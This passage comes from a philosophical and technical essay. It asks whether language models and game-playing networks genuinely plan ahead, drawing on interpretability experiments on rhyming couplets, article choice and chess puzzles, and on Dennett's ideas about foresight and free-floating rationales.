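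Some interventions cannot expose such a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the procedure forces the features to respond as the graph predicts. After it, the original model computes the consequences, so the prediction can fail. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on these details of the method.

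This is a good reply to the worry about planning. Planning requires only that the early state affect the last word and the words leading up to it, and the "rabbit" interventions tested both effects in the original model's output. Even if the graph were wrong about the steps in between, such as the features for comparisons, the model would still have planned.

The graph could also leave something out. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model gives opposites in French, they found that one crucial step worked by changing where the model directed its attention, which their graphs can't show. If the "rabbit" graph has a similar omission, the explanation is incomplete, but the interventions still changed the output.

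Ma and Rui worked on the original models rather than a replacement model, as did Maar and colleagues. Both teams also found that the line break matters to the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, so its importance isn't just a product of Anthropic's method. But their experiments don't confirm that Claude represents the word "rabbit" at the line break.

### Many mechanisms, one set of results

More than one explanation may correctly predict the result of every intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same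 answers, through different intermediate steps.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that fitted its activations. They also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms. They set an intermediate step in each algorithm to the value it would have had on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to parts of the network.

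The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same components for many tasks, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check whether the same is true there.

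Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can translate its activations into the algorithm's steps, so that changing a step has the same effect in both. This is known as causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a translation exists for any network and any algorithm if it can be arbitrarily complicated.

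They also showed this in practice, with a task in which a model reads something like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Their translations perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose internal numbers were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation, much as a powerful probe's success can come from the probe itself.

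The problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. The main experiments on rhymes either add and subtract directions or swap whole activations, so Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't undermine them. But researchers who look only at directions are assuming that the network stores plans as directions, and they may miss any it stores differently.

Even a single direction can mislead. Méloux and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and others that an intervention may activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the network's normal behaviour. To see how, suppose that the state at the line break consists of two numbers, a and b:

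- a is −1 after "fright" and +1 after "fear", but nothing later in the network uses it.
- b determines the rhyme whenever it isn't 0, but in normal use it is always 0.

The state is therefore (−1, 0) after "fright" and (1, 0) after "fear". Now suppose that researchers choose the direction in which a and b increase together. A state's position along this direction depends on a + b, which is −1 for "fright" and +1 for "fear". To move the "fright" state to the "fear" position, they have to add 1 to each number:

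(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Now b is 1, and the rhyme changes. The researchers have only turned on a number that the network never uses on its own, but it looks as if they have found where the network keeps its rhyme. If they had swapped the whole state, they would have got (1, 0), and the rhyme would not have changed because b would still be 0. Ma and Rui's method therefore avoids this particular mistake.

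According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied to Makelov that an explanation can still be useful if it lets us predict and control a network. That is reasonable if we want control, but it doesn't help us tell whether the network had a plan, because that depends on what the network does when nobody is controlling it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation, or that they might test each explanation against several criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that every network has a single ideal explanation, and they could be right even if present tests can't identify it. If every explanation that survives testing includes an early representation of "rabbit" that shapes the line, we can say that the model planned without knowing which explanation is correct. That conclusion is harder to support if one of the surviving explanations doesn't include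 a plan.

### A plan for line two or a record of line one?

Ma and Rui's swaps leave us with such a survivor. In one of their examples, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". When the model reaches the end of the first line, it might be in either of these states:

- It has a record of the sound "-ight". It writes the second line with little regard for the ending, and looks up the sound when it needs a rhyme.
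- It has a plan to end with "night". It writes about dawn because dawn leads up to that word.

If researchers swap in the state from the line ending in "fear", the model should switch to a new rhyme, such as "appear", whether they have edited its record of what it has just read or changed its plan for what to write. To separate the two explanations, they need to change the word while keeping the sound the same, or choose a word that doesn't rhyme at all.

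| Change made at the end of line one | If the model has only a record of the sound | If the model plans to write "night" |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the state from "fear" | The line rhymes with "fear" | The line rhymes with "fear" |
| Replace "night" with "light" | No consistent change | The line leads up to "light" |
| Replace "night" with "green" | The line still rhymes with "fright" | The line leads up to "green" |

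A successful replacement might produce "and hoped that someone brought a light". Both the new last word and the mention of someone bringing the light would matter, since dawn would no longer suit the ending.

Claude 3.5 Haiku passed both of the harder tests. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the ending as well as the ending itself. The line still rhymes with "grab it", so a changed record of the sound can't explain the difference. Such a change also can't explain the lines that ended in "green".

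The evidence from open models is weaker. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models towards "night" or "light" after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Changing the rhyming sound was much easier. The larger model's line break may therefore hold something more specific than a sound. But they derived the steering directions from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so they may have changed the topic rather than a planned word.

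A change in the middle of the line isn't enough to show a plan, either. When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, the words before it often changed too. To test whether these new words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and had the model supply it again, still steered towards the new rhyme. The model produced the rhyme about as often after the original words as after the new ones, so the steering had changed the earlier words without making them lead up to the rhyme any better.

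Maar and colleagues ran a version of this test that gives the earlier words more chance to affect the result. They removed the first line as well as the last word, so the model had to continue something like "And stood for years, enduring every" with no indication that it came from a poem. Every model they tested supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had helped to prepare for the rhyme.

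This result also blurs the distinction between a record and a plan. If a model uses the sound "-ight" to choose words that will make that rhyme possible, it is working towards an outcome, although it hasn't yet settled on a word. We could fairly call that a plan, just as someone can plan to eat out before choosing a restaurant. A record of the sound is not a plan if the model uses it only to choose the last word.

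Another experiment by Maar and colleagues shows how to check what an intervention has changed. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". It normally writes "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb, because the model never wrote "1" when they put "is" in the prompt without steering.

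That was one of their most successful prompts. Across all the questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time. When they steered in the other direction, from 1 to 3, the verb changed in 52.8% of cases, but the number never changed. So the same method may alter a plan in one case and only the grammar in another.

### Designing a better test

A more convincing study of couplets would use pairs of first lines that end in the same word, such as "fright", but reliably lead the model to end the second line with different words, such as "night" and "light". Researchers would replace the model's whole state at the line break after one first line with its state after the other. The model would have produced the inserted state itself, and the rhyming sound would stay the same. They would repeat the swap at the last word of the first line, since a plan might also be stored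 there.

Researchers would let the model write the entire second line and check whether it ended with the new word, "light". They would then remove that word and the first line, and ask an unaltered copy of the model to complete what was left. If the new line led up to "light", the copy should choose "light" more often than it does after the original line. To rule out a change of topic, they would include pairs of first lines about the same subject, and check whether the new word came at the end of the second line or just anywhere in it.

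For comparison, researchers would swap in states from unrelated lines and make random changes of the same size. They would also remove the information about the planned word without substituting another word. If the model had been relying on a plan, its lines should then lead up to their endings less well. Ma and Rui also suggest causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace everything their explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the behaviour survives.

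Finally, the researchers would choose the couplets and state their predictions before intervening, and report failures as well as successes. Lindsey and colleagues did some of this by testing a random sample of poems. But the words they added, "rabbit" and "green", rarely suit the first line, so a model has to be pushed towards them. A swap between "night" and "light" would test a choice that the model might have made without intervention.

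## Is trained look-ahead the system's own foresight, or only its training's?

Suppose a language model passed such a test, and we were confident that it had written its line to lead up to the word "light". A critic could accept this result and still deny that the model had shown foresight. The critic might say that training built a mechanism that represents useful words early, just as evolution built a pine cone that closes in damp air. Any foresight would then belong to training, and the model would only be running the mechanism that training built.

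### Reasons that an animal doesn't have

When a predator comes near, some ground-nesting birds drag a wing as if it were broken, which lures the predator away from the nest. Protecting the chicks is a good reason for this display, but the bird may not have that reason. If it has inherited a routine that begins whenever a predator approaches the nest, it can protect its chicks without representing what would otherwise happen to them.

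Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, gives the example of an animal diverting a predator and explains that the rationale is implicit in the animal's design. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". According to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017), he thought animals don't know what they are doing or why most of the time.

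Researchers can still use a rationale that the animal lacks. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, recommended describing animals such as vervet monkeys in terms of beliefs and goals, without committing too early to a theory of how they process information. If we ask what a bird that trails its wing would be trying to achieve, we soon find the reason for the display, but we still don't know whether the bird represents that reason.

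Another of Dennett's examples is a rat that eats a new kind of food and then receives an injection that makes it vomit. Afterwards the rat avoids food that looks and smells similar, even though the food was harmless. The rationale concerns the future, since food that came before sickness is likely to cause it again. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, says that the rat has a "cheap substitute" for a model of the world, which is easy to trick because it depends so heavily on smell.

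According to the critic, representing "rabbit" early makes it easier to write a line that rhymes, which explains why training might produce a model that looks ahead in this way. But it doesn't follow that the model itself has that reason for looking ahead.

### Four ways to test an option

Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), ranks creatures by how they find out which of their options are good. Thin ice on a pond would present the same danger to all four kinds:

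- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection tests it. Those that walk onto the ice drown, and those born with a tendency to avoid it leave more descendants.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions out and repeat the ones that bring rewards. One of them might fall through near the bank, climb out and stay off the ice in future.
- Popperian creatures try actions out in an inner environment first. As the philosopher Karl Popper put it, this lets their hypotheses die in their stead. One of them might stay on the bank because it has represented what would happen if it stepped off.
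- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, borrow thinking tools from others, especially words. One of them might read a warning sign.

The inner environment must hold accurate information in a form that weeds out bad moves before the creature makes them, but it doesn't have to be a miniature copy of the world. Dennett points out that pilots can learn what to do in a crisis from a flight simulator or, less effectively, from a book. He adds that a creature can get this information "either by inheritance or by acquisition". His ranking therefore gives the critic no reason to disqualify a network just because training installed its look-ahead.

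To place the networks in this ranking, we have to separate how they learned from what they do now. Dennett groups the learning of neural networks with Skinner's conditioning, and this suits the Sokoban agent, which acted and received rewards. It suits language models less well, because in the main stage of their training they predict the next token of existing text and the training procedure corrects them, so they don't try out actions. This is closer to a kind of learning that Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds to Dennett's ranking. His "Humean" creatures, named after David Hume, learn which events predict which others, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food.

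Once trained, a network usually keeps the same weights while it plays or writes, so in that respect its behaviour is as fixed as a Darwinian creature's. But it may still test options. The Sokoban agent is the most clearly Popperian of the three, because it can abandon a route before it pushes the box. Leela is more like what Dennett (2018) calls a rudimentary Popperian creature, in which each option immediately provokes a reaction for or against it, like a good or bad smell. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line, but nobody has shown that it tested the word against alternatives.

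But Claude learned from human writing, so it also has an enormous supply of the Gregorian creature's tools. It may have much of what defines the top kind in Dennett's ranking without clearly having what defines the kind just below. Godfrey-Smith discusses whether animals acquire such capacities in a fixed order, so that every species with a later one also has the earlier ones. There is no obvious reason for systems that learned from text to follow the same order. Dennett himself calls his four kinds "cartoons", so we shouldn't make too much depend on which kind a network belongs to.

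### When something else has already looked ahead

Leela provides the critic's best case. The network learned from a program that really did look ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues describe how:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search, which explores the moves it could make, the possible replies, and so on.
2. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and the part of the network that estimates who is winning judges the positions the search reaches. Moves that look better receive more visits.
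3. The program records how the search divided its visits among the moves available in the present position.
4. Training adjusts the policy network to bring its probabilities closer to those shares.

Suppose the search makes 800 visits, of which 600 go to a knight sacrifice, 160 to a rook move and 40 to a pawn move. The target probabilities t are then 75%, 20% and 5%. If the network gives each move m a probability p(m), its error is

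L = −Σ t(m) × ln p(m), summed over all the moves.

If the network gives the three moves probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, the error is about 1.89. If it matches the target exactly, the error falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value here. Training therefore pushes the network towards the sacrifice. The search may have favoured the sacrifice because it found a checkmate two moves later, but the network can match the target probabilities without representing that checkmate.

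On the critic's view, Leela is like a student who has memorised her teacher's conclusions. The teacher worked out that the sacrifice leads to mate, and the student plays it because she remembers it is good. The network's apparent foresight would then be a habit formed from the results of earlier searches.

No search takes place in the main training of a language model, but that training can also produce states that are useful later. Wu and colleagues explain how. Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the model's error when it predicts the token after position j, and let θ<sub>i</sub> be the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, so training combines their effects from all positions into one adjustment:

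adjustment = −η × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j ≥ i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>j</sub> / ∂θ<sub>i</sub>,

where η is the size of the step. The terms with j = i reduce the error at the position where the model is computing. The terms with j > i change what it computes at one position to reduce its error at a later one. In a text with 64 positions, there are 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, although many of these may be tiny.

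Suppose the training text contains a couplet whose second line ends in "night", and the model gives that word too low a probability. The attention layers carry information from the line break to the position where the model predicts that word. The training procedure works back along that path, calculates how the activations at the line break would have to differ to make "night" more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After many couplets, the model might represent likely rhymes at the line break, even if planning was not a training objective.

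These later errors can train a model to compute information for later predictions even when it doesn't help with the current one, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. They distinguish this from information that the model computes for its current prediction and that also helps later. When they removed the influence of later errors from GPT-2's training, the resulting model predicted better than an ordinary one at the start of a text but worse further into it. The ordinary model had apparently learned to give up a little early accuracy to improve its later predictions.

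The small network that stored sines is an example of a free-floating rationale. There was a reason to compute each sine early, but nothing suggests that the network represented the later sum. If "rabbit" in Claude worked the same way, the critic would be right.

### Why origin isn't enough

The critic can't simply credit the foresight to the training instead of the network, because training may not have any either. When a language model learns from a couplet, the second line is already written, and training works by hindsight, correcting errors the model has made. Natural selection doesn't look ahead either. *Dennett's Project*, another review of the 2017 book, published by the Christian Research Institute, calls selection blind and "devoid of foresight".

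If foresight could come only from something that already had it, nobody could ever have acquired it. Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming an intelligent source, and takes natural selection as the model for explaining it without one. People's ability to plan also comes from evolution and learning. A woman who takes an umbrella may have learned to carry one after getting soaked as a child. We still credit this morning's foresight to her, rather than to evolution or that soaking, because she is the one who represents arriving dry today and acts on it.

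This reply holds as long as the system still has something to work out. Block's conversation machine doesn't, because its makers chose all its responses in advance. A less extreme case is the "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass with a drop visible beneath it. Infants who have just learned to crawl hang back from the glass, even if they have never fallen. Dennett says their ancestors' experience makes them err on the side of safety. If the sight of a drop triggers fear and nothing else, the infant isn't foreseeing a fall, because its reaction doesn't include a representation of falling, not because it inherited the reaction.

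We can ask who or what selected the look-ahead mechanism, what computes the plan in a particular case, and whether the system understands why planning helps.

| | What selected the mechanism? | What computes the particular plan? | Does the system grasp why planning helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with a fixed routine | Natural selection | Nothing, because there is no plan | No |
| Leela's policy network | Training on search results | The network, if it looks ahead | No evidence that it does |
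| Sokoban agent | Training on rewards | The network | No evidence that it does |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | Training, mostly on human text | The network | Unclear, since its explanations may not describe what it does |
| Person taking an umbrella | Natural selection and experience | The person's brain | Usually to some extent |

Whether a system has foresight about a particular outcome depends on the middle column. Requiring it to understand why planning helps would exclude too much of what people do. In a review of the 2017 book, The New York Review of Books points out that we do most things, including moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob, for "reasons that are not our reasons". Someone who says "an" because "accountant" is coming next rarely knows why it helps to choose a noun early. Dennett likewise says that a Popperian creature doesn't need to ask itself what to think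 about next, but only has to work as if it had asked.

A system can therefore have foresight even though the reason it has a planning mechanism is free-floating. The Sokoban agent needs to represent where a box will end up and choose its next push because of that, but it doesn't need to represent that planning solves more levels.

### Do the networks work out anything new?

Leela does better on this test than the critic's comparison with a student suggests. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the positions in the forgotten puzzles most likely never occurred in training. The puzzles Leela solved came from the same public collection, so their positions probably didn't occur in training either. The network can't have memorised the search's result for a position it has never encountered.

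The training target records how often the search visited each currently available move, but not the lines of play that made a move attractive. In the earlier puzzle with the sacrifice on g6, the target for that position would include the knight move but not the rook's later move to h4. Training on other positions could teach the network that such rook moves are strong once they become possible. The network would still have to connect the two moves in a new position, and the experiments by Jenner and colleagues suggest that it does.

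So the network seems to have learned something more general than a set of answers, though it is still disputed whether that is a method of looking ahead or a large collection of flexible patterns. But if Leela does use a future rook move to choose a knight move in a new position, having learned to do so from a search is no reason to deny it credit for foresight. We would credit a student with finding a checkmate in a game her teacher had never seen, even though the teacher taught her how to calculate.

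The forgotten puzzles show that habit can still determine the network's move. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 99.4% of them, the search used in training favoured the winning move, but the network's caution kept it from choosing that move. Dennett describes people doing something similar when they reject a hypothesis without testing it because they "don't like the smell of it". The critic's charge of habit is fair for these puzzles, but it doesn't follow that habit also produced the moves that Leela found.

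The Sokoban agent is harder for the critic to explain away, because it learned from reward alone and had no planner to copy. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on one set of levels and tested them on another, so the routes they found were unlikely to be tied to particular boards. The agent also builds routes from both ends, unlike the planning methods common in reinforcement learning. Its plans appeared in training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation. Training evidently favoured networks that could form plans, but the network had to work out each route for itself.

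Language models are in between. People who wrote the couplets in the training text often planned their rhymes, so a model might reproduce the results of their foresight. Hanna and Ameisen deliberately chose tasks that the models had probably met during training. This makes it more likely that a model has stored "an accountant" almost as if it were one long word, in which case writing "an" would require no planning.

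Hanna and Ameisen consider this objection and point to another of their tasks, in which the model reads that 4 of 5 dogs have left and has to continue "Now there" with "is" rather than "are", because one dog remains. It is much less plausible that "is 1 dog left" is a single stored unit, and the model has to work out the number before it can choose the verb. They also found that the features for a planned word seem to represent the word in general and not to be reserved for planning. If so, the model chooses an article using its general knowledge of accountants, rather than a link that training built only for that purpose.

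A short sum or a familiar verb leaves the model little to work out. Claude's line that moves from a silver moon to a "verdant green" meadow is a better example. The people who wrote the training text may have taught Claude how to prepare for a last word, but they probably didn't work out how to reach this one, which researchers had imposed. This supports crediting Claude with the steps towards "green", but not with choosing it as the goal.

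### Does foresight need goals of one's own?

The critic might now accept that the networks work out their own plans, but object that the goals belong to someone else. Programmers decided that Leela should win at chess and that the Sokoban agent should push boxes onto targets. Similarly, a map application finds a route to a destination its user chose, and we may hesitate to call that foresight.

But people often use foresight to pursue goals they didn't choose. Suppose a client hires a navigator to take a yacht to an island, and the navigator expects a storm and changes course to avoid it. She foresaw the storm even though the client chose the destination. The critic may answer that she took the job for reasons of her own, such as earning a living, whereas nobody offered Leela the choice of playing chess. This is a real difference, but it concerns why she is sailing to the island and doesn't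 affect how she used the expected storm to choose her course.

Animals don't choose their most basic goals either. A rat didn't decide to like sugar, just as the Sokoban agent didn't choose to be rewarded for putting boxes on targets. Dennett says that Skinnerian creatures depend on being born with the right "reinforcers", which determine what they find rewarding, and that any born with reward and punishment reversed would be doomed.

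Still, having a goal is different from having something at stake. A rat benefits from finding food and dies without it, but Leela gains nothing from winning, as far as anyone knows. If "foresight" means prudence, or care for one's own future, there is no evidence that any of these networks has it. But we also use the word for people who anticipate what will happen to others, or even what will happen in a game they don't care about, such as a bored child who sees that her opponent will be checkmated in two moves.

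A more serious limitation is that a network may be unable to use its knowledge for any other goal. Dennett describes experiments in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. When experimenters later added something the rats valued, these rats found it much more easily than rats new to the maze. They had learned their way around before they had that goal. Nobody has shown that the Sokoban agent could use its knowledge of routes for anything except getting boxes onto targets, so its foresight may be very narrow even if it is the agent's own.

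Language models can pursue many goals that their users give them. In the rabbit couplet, the goal of writing a rhyming second line came from the prompt and from training, but the model itself selected "rabbit" as the last word and then wrote towards it. The navigator does much the same when she picks a harbour to shelter in on the way to an island her client chose.

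## Do a few planning circuits show that a model generally has foresight?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as its last word and wrote towards it, it showed some foresight in that line. Statements such as "language models plan ahead" go much further. There are three claims to separate:

1. The model planned in this case.
2. The model can plan in cases of this kind.
3. The model generally plans.

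A successful intervention on one couplet can establish the first claim. The second requires testing a variety of couplets, although the model doesn't have to plan in all of them. A chess player who misses a combination may still be able to calculate, and Leela sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move.

The third claim could mean that the model plans most of the time, or that it plans across a wide range of tasks when planning would help. Most people act out of habit for much of the day, but we credit them with foresight because they can plan things as different as a holiday, a budget and a dinner. A model that wrote "an" because it planned to write "accountant" a million times a day would plan often, but we would hesitate to credit it with general foresight. Range therefore seems to matter more than frequency, but researchers need a good sample of cases to establish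 either.

### How researchers choose their cases

The case studies described so far are not such a sample. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and planning could be more or less common in that quarter than in the full set, depending on which prompts their method suits. Suppose a model plans on 20 of 100 prompts, and the method explains 25 prompts, 16 with planning and 9 without. Planning would then appear in 64% of the explained prompts but only 20% of all prompts. If the model instead plans on 60 of the 100, and the method explains 5 of those and 20 of the others, planning would appear in only 20% of the explained prompts but 60% of all prompts.

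Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for Claude. A single feature for "rabbit" makes a plan easy to find, but researchers could easily miss a plan spread over many features.

Jenner and colleagues kept only about one in 40 of the chess puzzles they started with, selecting positions that probably required look-ahead. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but results from such a selected sample can't show how often the model uses look-ahead in chess generally.

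The random sample of 25 poems comes closer to supporting the second claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually ended its line with the word researchers had added. This is good evidence that the model can write towards a given word in a short rhyming poem, but much weaker evidence about how it writes a letter or a computer program.

### The same couplet without a plan

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion adjustable numbers. They used the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The model's reply was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They applied their test for planning at each step of the line, and no feature passed.

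Lindsey and colleagues then traced what had led to "habit". One group of features responded to sounds, and another to compulsion, in phrases such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Claude seems to have combined sound and meaning there, as the researchers had expected.

The search could have missed a plan. The researchers examined features from only one part of each layer, and these came from a tool trained on the base version of Gemma, which has no instruction tuning. They also studied only one couplet, so even if Gemma wrote this line without a plan, it may plan others.

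To examine more cases, they took the first 60 problems that the model solved from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short Python programming exercises. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they couldn't classify the other 36 as either.

In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. Python normally sorts by the first item in each pair, so the program needs an extra instruction. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which leaves room for that instruction. A feature for "1", the number Python uses for the second item, was already active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed the test.

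Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when Gemma plans. The model switched between planning and improvisation on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next. The count of 13 planned exercises therefore doesn't measure how much of each program the model planned.

The base version solved all 11 of the exercises that the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had planned. The planned exercises may have been harder. But the researchers found that the base version often planned too, sometimes towards the wrong thing. In an exercise that required a formula containing "n + 2", it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote the wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right one. A model can evidently plan badly, so we can't measure how often it plans by counting its correct answers.

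### Twenty-three models that pass

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers used ten families of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "light". For each family, a model wrote 50 second lines for each of 20 first lines, making 1,000 couplets per family. They then steered the model towards another family by changing its activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In almost every model, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

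The earlier words often changed to suit the new rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then hid the first line and had the model supply the last word of the second line again. It produced the new rhyme for lines written under steering about as often as it produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

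Maar and colleagues also tested questions with one-word answers, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" that take different articles. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models.

The result for articles is harder to interpret than the result for rhymes. The researchers derived the steering direction by comparing questions whose answers begin with "an" with those whose answers begin with "a". That direction could include information about the article itself, in which case the model might change the article without having represented "heart". This is a real possibility because, in their experiment with lost keys, steering often changed "are" and "is" without changing the number that followed.

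### When "accountant" calls for "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied fewer models but traced their planning in more detail. They compared five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, which includes the description of an accountant, 353 of the 458 descriptions call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

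All five models usually wrote "a" when they should have. The two smallest never wrote "an", and the middle two sometimes did. Only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

The researchers then set the features for the planned noun to zero. This made the correct article less likely when it was "an", but made almost no difference when it was "a", even though the features were about equally common in both cases. The model seems to use "a" by default, with the planned noun affecting the choice only when "a" would be wrong. So even within one simple task, a model can represent the coming word in both cases but use it to choose an earlier word in only one.

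In the task about how many dogs remain, models with at least 8 billion parameters always got "is" right, while smaller ones mostly failed. The smaller ones could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The models did worse in Spanish, where they had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Even the best got "la" right at most 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the planned nouns. This may be because Qwen3 isn't very good at Spanish. In Chinese, which it handles well, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The researchers swapped the features for the planned nouns in ten sentences that called for different measure words. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

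Rhyming requires a model to plan over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by their definition. But the earlier words hardly led up to the new rhyme, so they found little backward planning.

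The researchers did find a few features in the couplets that promoted a particular word, such as "night", shortly before it appeared. They tested these features by using them to steer models partway through children's stories. Sometimes the model led up to the word with a suitable phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and prepared for it. These features may let a model plan a phrase, but they are poor evidence that it plans a whole line.

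### How much of the disagreement is about criteria?

| Study | Models | Task | What counts as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhyming poems | A feature for a specific word shapes the line | Features for planned words in about half the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | The rabbit couplet | A feature for a specific word changes the next token and later ones | Improvised |
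| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 60 coding exercises | The same | 13 planned, 11 improvised, 36 without a label |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Couplets | Steering changes the rhyming sound, and earlier words make it likelier | All plan, smaller ones less well |
| Maar and colleagues | The same 23 | Questions answered by a noun | Steering changes the noun and its article | All plan |
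| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | "A" or "an" | Features for the noun affect the article | Reliable only in the largest, partial in the middle two |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The same five | Couplets | The sound affects the rhyme, and earlier words prepare for it | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate planning for sounds from planning for specific words. Suppose a model stores the sound "-ight" and uses it to choose a phrase such as "bathed in a golden", without having chosen "light". It would pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Nainani and colleagues' test, which requires a specific word. Maar and colleagues had much less success steering two Gemma models towards a specific word than towards a sound, and they suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger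 models. This fits well with Nainani and colleagues' finding that a small Gemma model improvised.

The studies also test in different ways whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer the model, so it can retrieve the new sound at the last moment whatever the earlier words are. Weak preparation would make little difference in that test, but it could be detectable when Maar and colleagues hide the first line. Both results could be correct if models prepare for rhymes but rarely depend on that preparation.

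The results on whether models plan their choice of "a" or "an" differ mainly because the studies set different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues accept a small change in how often a model writes "an" as evidence, whereas Hanna and Ameisen test whether the model chooses the correct article. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for planned words in models that often chose the wrong article, and they call these models' planning "nascent". Maar and colleagues say that the weaker planning they found in small models is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusions.

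"Universal" is therefore a misleading description of Maar and colleagues' findings. They have good evidence that a rhyming sound can influence earlier words in every model they tested. This supports the second claim for couplets, if planning is meant in a weak sense. The third claim remains open because they tested only two main kinds of task.

Even under the same criterion for planning, results differ between models and between tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the same couplet about a carrot, but only Claude seems to have represented the last word of its line early. Gemma planned some coding exercises and improvised others. Qwen3 models of the same size succeeded on one kind of grammatical agreement and failed on another. This suggests that planning itself varies, not just how it is defined.

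### One ability or many?

Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal. A small model can't learn everything that would improve its predictions, so it first learns what helps most. It may learn to choose between "is" and "are" by looking ahead, because the problem is common and the solution is simple, but never learn to prepare for a rhyme. On this view, a model has a collection of planning abilities with no single mechanism behind them.

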